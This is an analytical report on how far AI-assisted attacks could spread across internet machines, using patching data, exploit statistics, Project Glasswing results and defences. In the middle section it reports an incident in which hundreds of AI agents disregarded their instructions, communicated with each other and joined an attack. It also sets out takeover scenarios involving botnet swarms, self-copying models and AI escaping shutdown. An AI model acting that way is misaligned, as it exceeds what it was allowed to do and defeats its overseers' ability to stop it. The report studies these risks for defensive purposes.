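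### Why the shares for several flaws don't add up

If an attacker has exploits for several flaws, the share of machines with at least one of those flaws is between the share with the most common flaw and the sum of the shares for each flaw, capped at 100%.

Infosecurity Magazine's *29,000 Servers Remain Unpatched Against Microsoft Exchange Flaw* reports that 29,000 servers lacked the fix for one flaw in August 2025. A year later, nearly 22,000 lacked the fix for another. Adding the two gives about 51,000, but this counts twice any server that missed both fixes, so the number of different servers is between 29,000 and 51,000. The United States and Germany had the most unpatched servers both times, in similar proportions. This is weak evidence that many of the servers were the same, because the proportions would also match if they only reflected where Exchange is popular.

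There is better evidence that machines missing one patch tend to be missing others. GreyNoise found that one way the PaperCut attacker gained domain administrator control was through Windows flaws from 2021, which those victims had never patched. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* that the oldest software versions Censys tracked barely changed over nine months, while exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63%. Each new flaw in old software therefore tends to affect machines that were already vulnerable.

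The estimate depends heavily on whether the same servers tend to have several flaws. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten flaws each affect 5% of servers, so between 5% and 50% of servers have at least one. If the flaws were independent, the share would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Suppose instead that a tenth of the servers are neglected and have a 41% chance of missing each patch, while the rest have a 1% chance. Each flaw still affects 5% of all servers, but only 19% have at least one. That 19% includes nearly every neglected server and about a tenth of the others.

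The same bounds work for different products if we add machines instead of percentages. Shadowserver's 2026 counts include 511,000 end-of-life copies of IIS and unpatched servers for Exchange (22,000), Zimbra (8,200), SmarterMail (6,000) and SharePoint (800). The upper bound is the sum, about 548,000, and the lower bound is the IIS count alone. Exchange and SharePoint both run on IIS, so some of their servers are probably already in that count. These totals leave out products nobody has counted, and an end-of-life server doesn't always have a usable flaw.

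### From machines to organisations

An intruder who wants to get into an organisation needs only one open machine. If each machine has a chance p of being open, it has a chance 1 − p of being sound. When the machines are independent, the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n, so:

Chance that at least one machine is open = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With ten machines it is 18%, and with 200 it is 98%.

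Consider a case where 1,000 organisations have 50 machines each, and 1,000 of the 50,000 machines are open to attack. If the open machines are spread at random, about 640 of the organisations have at least one. Most machines are then sound, yet most organisations can be entered, so two people who cite these claims against each other may agree on the facts.

"Can be entered" is accurate only if p is the share of machines that an attacker can reach and successfully attack. If attacks succeed on only 40% of the open machines, p falls from 2% to 0.8%, and the share of organisations an attacker can enter falls from 64% to 33%.

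The formula also assumes that each machine's chance of having a gap is independent of the others'. But one administrator often looks after all 50 of an organisation's machines with the same tool, and tends to patch all of them or none. If every organisation did this, the 1,000 open machines would belong to just 20 organisations, and an attacker could enter only 2% of organisations. At the other extreme, each organisation would have exactly one open machine, and an attacker could enter every organisation.

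Vulnerable services in German hospitals seem to be heavily clustered. About 14% of the services were vulnerable, and organisations had 11 services on average. The formula predicts that 81% of the organisations would have at least one vulnerable service, but Klick and colleagues found one at only 36%. Some of the gap arises because large hospitals have many more services than small ones, but shared management probably contributes too.

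Shared management leaves fewer organisations open to attack at any one time, but it makes a successful attack worse. If one password works on all 50 machines, an intruder who steals it from the vulnerable one can also control the 49 secure ones. A contractor that manages many organisations extends the same risk to all its customers. The formula covers only the chance that an intruder has a way in, not how much they could control afterwards.

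### What a stock of zero-days would change

Against a zero-day, f is close to 100% for the machines that run the product, so the chain shortens to N × a × e × h. This was nearly true of PaperCut in August 2026. All versions were vulnerable, according to WA SOC's *PaperCut MF and NG Remote Code Execution* (2026), a notice from Western Australia's government. The security company Arctic Wolf dates the first exploitation to 26 August. PaperCut issued its first emergency patch the next day and two more patches by 1 September.

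A zero-day adds more to an attack's reach when owners normally patch well. In the Exchange example, raising f from 60% to 100% raises the middle result only from 7,900 to 13,200, because so many servers were already vulnerable. For SharePoint, about 200 of 8,500 servers still lacked the fix for one flaw in August. A zero-day would have exposed all 8,500, more than 40 times as many. The increase is larger still for laptops and phones that update themselves, so owners who keep their devices patched would lose the most protection.

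A stock of zero-days would also affect h. Owners who discover a break-in can clean their machines, and the maker can issue a patch. That shuts out an attacker with only one exploit, but an attacker with 20 could use another to get back in. How long control lasts would depend on how fast the attacker could find new flaws compared with how fast makers and owners could respond.

But zero-days in server software wouldn't be enough to reach most of the world's machines. Services that answer strangers number about 1.2 billion at most, or 4% of the number of devices. To get further, an attacker would need flaws in home routers, in an update system, or in programs that receive messages from strangers through a company's servers. An attacker can reach a program of the last kind on a phone behind a home router as easily as a web server. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack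 the internet*, reports that Calif's researchers have already used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack people's WeChat accounts and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

Past patching data is a poor guide to such an attack. The survival curve measures how fast owners install a patch once it exists, while the number of victims of a zero-day depends on how long it takes someone to notice the attack and the maker to write a patch. The record of past zero-days isn't much better, because they were scarce. Attackers used many of them only on a few chosen targets, since each use risked exposing the flaw. If AI made zero-days easy to replace, attackers would have less reason to hold back. Owners might also respond to a mass attack by disconnecting machines, which a patching curve doesn't measure.

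*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the damage directly, without using patching rates. Halstead and Righetti, who work at the AI policy research group GovAI, argue that the main obstacle to a destructive worm is obtaining an "elite exploit", which works on widely used software, gives high privileges and spreads without any action by the user. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya appeared within two months after such exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency.

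The researchers asked 17 to 21 experts and forecasters per round to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These estimates are in money, so they can't give a value for e or h. An elite exploit also doesn't have to be a zero-day. WannaCry used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti say both dates now look conservative because the survey predates Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

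### Three readings of the same figures

**A very capable AI could take over a large part the world's computers.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He cites the Hugging Face incident and argues that more capable agents with the same disregard for their instructions could have caused a catastrophe. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that about 1,200 of the agents in that incident had found a way to communicate, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack.

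Amodei disputes e and h because he expects agents to succeed far more often than past attackers and to keep what they take. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute on the second point. He says an AI could rent or hack hardware outside its developer's control, and then "there's no one to turn you off".

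The claim could be true of "the entire internet" only if a × f were also far higher than anyone has measured. Sabin notes that Amodei gave few specifics. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article about the warning, says the Mirai botnet peaked at over 600,000 devices. A botnet of 1% of today's 32 billion devices would be more than 500 times as large.

Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, suggested a way around this when he told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. That would raise an estimate of how many machines an attack could reach, because the attacker could use the suppliers' own update systems. In 2024, a faulty update from a security firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. It showed how many organisations depend on one supplier, and that an attacker could cause global disruption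 without controlling most machines.

Other specialists doubt that a takeover is feasible. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify calls it nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies, and asks "what 'take over' means operationally". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute says that a swarm needs models and computing power, which he calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, similarly told Ortutay that very few computers in the world can host the best models. This objection is strong against a worm that carries its own model but weak against an ordinary worm written by AI. Thickstun also said the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that models could copy themselves to other systems. Air and colleagues have since provided some evidence of this, on servers they made easy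 to break into.

**AI mostly speeds up known attacks.** Jack Cable told Sabin that AI models are largely exploiting kinds of flaws that defenders have "known about for decades" and know how to prevent. Michael Morgenstern of DayBlink Consulting agreed that none of the attacks were new. Similarly, Blackpoint thought the main effect of AI in the PaperCut case was to reduce the human effort involved.

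People who hold this view expect more attempts but doubt that AI will push f above what poor patching already allows. If they are right, N × a × f remains the limit, and AI helps attackers get closer to it. Real attacks so far mostly support this view. The strongest evidence against it is that agents have found zero-days in Artifactory and MONAI Label, and that an AI model helped find PHP2Shell. If such finds become common in widely used software, f will no longer depend mainly on how owners patch.

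Bob Rudis of GreyNoise argued that defenders gain more from AI in the end, after Anthropic announced its 2025 espionage case. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes him as saying that AI speeds things up only "for a TINY FRACTION of adversaries" and that "defenders (in theory) have the data advantage".

Rudis said this before the 2026 campaigns, in which several groups used agents, so his "tiny fraction" may be out of date. His point about data mainly concerns f and h. Defenders can examine their own code and watch their own networks, so AI could help them fix flaws before anyone exploits them and remove intruders sooner.

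Finding a flaw lowers f only after owners install the fix, which Ortutay reports can take years at smaller companies, schools and hospitals. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about giving trusted defenders a powerful model four months before everyone else. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted that four months would be enough.

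## Choosing defences that lower the estimate

Any defence lowers one of the factors in the chain, so the choice depends on how far each factor can fall and how much it costs to lower it. Researchers have run few trials of defences, and much of the best evidence comes from comparing scans from before and after a change.

### Taking services off the internet

The largest measured effects are on a, the share of machines that are reachable. US water utilities took more than 97% of their exposed control screens offline after Censys found them. Internet providers can protect many customers at once. In the IPv6 networks that Xie and colleagues compared with an earlier scan, the number of devices offering a web service on port 8080 fell by 98%, probably because of stricter filtering.

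Taking a service off the internet makes it harder for legitimate users to reach. An engineer who could open a pump's control screen from home now has to drive to the site or connect through a VPN, a private link into the organisation's network. VPN equipment must itself be reachable from the internet, and attackers often target it. VulnCheck reports that the large majority of companies making such "edge" equipment had newly exploited flaws in their products in the first half of 2026. Putting 100 servers behind one VPN device leaves one machine to patch instead of 100, but a flaw in that device may expose them all.

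### Updating and replacing software

Automatic updates look like the best defence for lowering f, the share of reachable machines with an unfixed flaw. In Qualys' data, the median repair time was under 14 days for flaws on laptops and other user machines, most of which update automatically, and 125 days for a flaw in WebLogic. These are different products with different owners, so automation may not explain the whole gap. Updates can also fail badly. A faulty one grounded flights in 2024, and owners of important servers often want to test updates before installing them.

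Automatic updates don't help once a product reaches end of life. In December 2026, 60% of reachable German Exchange servers ran versions that had reached that point. Of the other 40%, nine in ten had a recent update. If every owner of an old server moved to the current version and updated it as reliably as those who already use it, f would fall from 60% to 10%, and the middle estimate for Exchange would fall from 7,900 servers to about 1,300. This is optimistic, because people who have put off replacing a server for years may put off updating the new one too. They would also have to pay for the new software and the move.

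Asking owners to secure their devices themselves is cheaper but seems to achieve little. Van Harten and colleagues also watched their 28 participants try to follow the advice to change a default password. In 33 of 84 attempts, participants found no password setting at all. In 50, they found the password for their online account with the maker instead, and 49 times they believed they had followed the advice. Only one attempt reached a password on the device itself, and that password was already unique to the unit. Owners don't have to do this task if the maker ships the device with secure settings.

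### Filters and a second login step

Filters and multi-factor login lower e, the share of attempts that succeed. A web filter stopped at least one PaperCut break-in, but nobody has reported how many of the targets had a filter, so we can't calculate a success rate from this case. Filters sometimes block legitimate visitors, and attackers can rephrase a request to get past them. A filter is most useful as temporary protection until the owner installs a patch.

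Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Researchers at Microsoft estimated in 2023 that it reduced the risk of an account being compromised by about 99%, even when the password had leaked. They didn't assign the extra step at random, so part of the difference may be due to its users being more careful, but the effect is so large that most of it is probably real.

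The 99% figure applies only to attacks that need a login, and the PaperCut attacker didn't need one. Even perfect protection against stolen credentials would have directly prevented only the 13% of breaches in Verizon's collection that began with them. In the chain, multi-factor login belongs mainly in the separate run for leaked passwords.

### Separated networks and limited accounts

An organisation can lower h, the share of successes that give lasting or wide control, by limiting what an intruder can reach from the first machine. Suppose one administrator password works on 50 machines. If the organisation splits the machines into five groups of ten, each with its own password, a stolen password opens only ten machines. This makes extra work for the staff, who may then ask for exceptions, and each exception connects two groups again.

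There are no good trials of this in real organisations. The closest evidence is from the UK institute's Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol never completed and GPT-6.2 Astra completed every time. This suggests that a design can stop one generation of models and fail completely against the next, at least when nobody is watching for intruders.

### What happens when owners are told of a flaw

Researchers who find thousands of vulnerable websites often email the companies that host them. Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) report in *Behind the Curtain* that response and repair rates averaged 20% to 30% in earlier studies of such notifications. To find out why the rates are so low, they interviewed people at 24 hosting providers and web agencies in 11 countries between August 2024 and June 2025.

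Most of the providers said they handled notifications routinely. They removed phishing pages and malicious software, but saw the flaws that let attackers in as the customer's problem and often blamed negligent website owners. Customers pay little for shared hosting, where many websites run on one server, and providers see so many break-ins each day that investigating each one isn't worth the cost. The companies that agreed to an interview may be more attentive than the rest, so the typical provider could be harder to persuade.

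If a quarter of the owners of vulnerable Exchange servers fixed them after being notified, f would fall from 60% to 45%, and the middle estimate would fall from 7,900 to about 5,900. The effect of the notification itself would be smaller, because some of those owners would have patched anyway. A trial can measure that effect only if it leaves one group of owners unnotified.

Notifications can work much better when they go to someone able and willing to act. A federal agency helped the water utilities, and IPIDEA could itself block Kimwolf's route into home networks.

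### Laws that put the duty on makers

The UK's ban on shared default passwords in new consumer devices took effect on 29 April 2024. Makers must also give a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by stating a very short one.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software with a digital connection. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. Makers must provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time.

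Both laws should lower f, but slowly. If owners replace a tenth of their devices each year, half the devices in use at the end of 2032 will still predate the EU's main rules. Sellers of unofficial TV boxes may also ignore the rules.

It's hard to tell how much the UK ban has achieved. The six devices on which Van Harten and colleagues found no shared password came from the Netherlands, where the UK law doesn't apply. Makers may sell the same version in both countries, or may have dropped shared passwords for other reasons.

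### How AI models find flaws and write patches

An AI model can search for flaws by reading a program's code and looking for places where the program fails to check its input. It then writes an input that should make the program fail and runs the program on it. If the program crashes or reveals data it shouldn't, the model has found a possible flaw, which a person or another model can try to reproduce.

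Models have quickly become better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla later found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

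To write a patch, the model changes the code, then checks that the harmful input no longer works and that the program still does its job. These checks cover only the inputs tested, so a patch that blocks one attack may let through a slightly different attack on the same flaw.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before models of similar ability became widely available. Within about a month, Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without announcing who found them.

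Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and publishes a running count of the results. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

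Not every report went through every stage. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to the maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) without an outside review. The other 1,862 were reviewed first, so up to about 4,100 confirmed findings had not been reported by that route. Some of these flaws will have been known already. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed.

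About 12% of the reported flaws had a patch, double the 6% in May, even though many of the reports were recent. The May share is based on 97 patches for 1,596 reports, which Coopersmith (2026) quotes from the same count in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats it. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a patch. The 629 is the better count of patches. Dividing either number by all 37,966 candidates makes the maintainers look slower than they are, since they can't fix flaws that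 nobody has reported to them.

The number of duplicates in the ledger also rose from two to over 1,600 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise came from Anthropic cleaning up its list. It doesn't show that anyone else found the same flaws, although VulnCheck took it as a sign that other people were finding them first.

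VulnCheck has stronger evidence for its doubts about the quality of the reports. Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2% covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. They confirmed six vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and decided the other 19 weren't vulnerabilities. That is a confirmation rate of 24%, far below 94.2%, though one well-tested project is a poor guide to the rest. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

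Smaller efforts have fixed a larger share of what they found. Cornelißen's own project, KIberschutz, reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and 80% of the flaws now have a fix. It checks each finding before reporting it to a maintainer, and includes proof. Companies can also act faster on their own code. Anthropic says business customers used one of its tools to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

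### How many of these flaws attackers have used

By 9 November, VulnCheck had linked 442 published CVEs to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them (0.45%). Attackers use about 1% of recent flaws in general, which would be four or five of the 442. At that rate, the chance of seeing two or fewer is nearly one in five, so the numbers don't show that the flaws linked to Anthropic are less useful to attackers than others. In VulnCheck's broader count, attackers had used 1.3% of the flaws found with AI, which is closer to the ordinary rate.

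A low share could mean that owners patched in time, that the flaws were hard to use, or that attackers haven't tried them yet. The share also leaves out flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret. The 0.45% therefore can't measure how much Glasswing has improved security.

### Why finding a flaw is only the start

Finding a flaw lowers f only after someone has confirmed the flaw and a patch has been written, released and installed. Suppose a scanner reports 1,000 real flaws, each affecting the same number of machines. If 12% of the flaws have a patch, and owners have installed each patch on 65% of the affected machines (Qualys' average after four weeks), patching has removed only about 8% of the exposure.

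In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them by then, so the average covers only the 14% that were patched soonest. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The PHP2Shell patch came out ten weeks after Calif's report, when attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws.

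Since October, open-source projects have been able to sign up for Anthropic's scanner and receive reports that no person has checked. This removes the queue at Anthropic but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which excludes many of the projects that most need help.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look, as in Google's exploit_agent case. Suppose a defender finds a flaw that no attacker knows about. If nobody publishes a fix, attackers may still find the flaw, with probability q, and every affected machine is then open. If the maker releases a patch and attackers turn it into an exploit by day 28, 35% of the affected machines are still open on that day, based on Qualys' average curve. The patch lowers the expected number of machines open on day 28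 only if q is above 35%.

The threshold is much lower in practice because attackers ignore most patches. If they turn one patch in ten into an exploit, publishing helps whenever q is above 3.5%. Attackers with good AI models are more likely to find the flaw themselves, which strengthens the case for publishing, but they can also turn more patches into exploits, which weakens it. Owners whose software no longer gets updates are exposed whether attackers find a flaw themselves or learn of it from a fix for a supported version, because if their old version shares the flaw, they have no patch to install.

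### Gaps that official fixes leave

Even an installed patch may not fix the flaw it was written for. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) collected 101 known flaws in open-source software and wrote several test attacks for each. For 40 of the flaws, at least one attack still worked after the official fix.

One example is plexus-utils, which unpacks archive files for many Java projects. Its 2016 fix was meant to keep files inside a chosen folder, but it checked only that each file's path began with the folder's path, so a neighbouring folder with a longer version of the same name also passed. The project fixed this flaw more than nine years later.

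The researchers could trace what later happened to 23 gaps. Developers had closed 14 of them, after a median of just over two years, and the other nine were still open in August 2026. Some of those nine may be impossible for an outsider to reach.

The 40% comes from flaws the researchers chose because they could reproduce them, and they looked hard for gaps, so it isn't an estimate for all patches. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) reports a much lower share in public records. Of 25,113 open-source CVEs with a linked patch, 641 (2.6%) had an incomplete fix that needed a later one, and another 119 had a fix that introduced a new bug. These records include only the gaps that somebody noticed and listed, so the true share is probably higher. Scans that judge a server by its version number count it as fixed in either case, which makes f look too low.

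Iranmanesh and colleagues also used AI agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to write patches. One agent demonstrated an attack and another patched the code to block it. The first agent then attacked the patched program and found another way in during 41 of 101 runs. The patching agent had to block each new attack too.

This contest improved the patches. They blocked 84.7% of the test attacks that the official fixes block, compared with 78.1% for patches written in a single pass. Of the attacks that get past the official fixes, they blocked 62.5%, compared with 42.1%. The average cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per flaw. The AI patches still let through 15% of the attacks that the official fixes stop, so they were not better in every respect. But at about $2 each, maintainers could afford to run such a contest on every patch, including those they write themselves.

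### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Anthropic argues that models like Mythos Preview will eventually help defenders more than attackers, because developers can find flaws before they release their software. It cites the number of fixes in Firefox and partners who say they now find bugs more than ten times as fast. It also warns of a dangerous period first, while people find flaws faster than they patch them. Anthropic sells the models it recommends to defenders, but Mozilla can confirm or deny the number of Firefox fixes.

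VulnCheck thinks that the effect so far has been "real but modest" and that giving defenders better models currently helps them more than it helps attackers. Its evidence is that early exploitation held steady while the number of new CVEs rose, but those data end in June, before the jump in zero-days that Google counted in August.

The main objection to the optimistic view is that defenders already know of more flaws than they have people to fix. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports this view from security experts, and VulnCheck sells data to companies with this problem. Anthropic largely agrees about the shortage, but there is disagreement over whether repair can catch up. The cheap AI patches in the study by Iranmanesh and colleagues are some evidence that writing fixes needn't remain the slowest step, though installing them is harder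 to speed up with a better model.

The answer therefore probably differs between products. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so once Mozilla fixes a flaw, attackers soon can't use it against most Firefox users. An Exchange 2016 server will stay vulnerable to every new flaw in its code until somebody replaces it, and better AI gives attackers more of those flaws to use.
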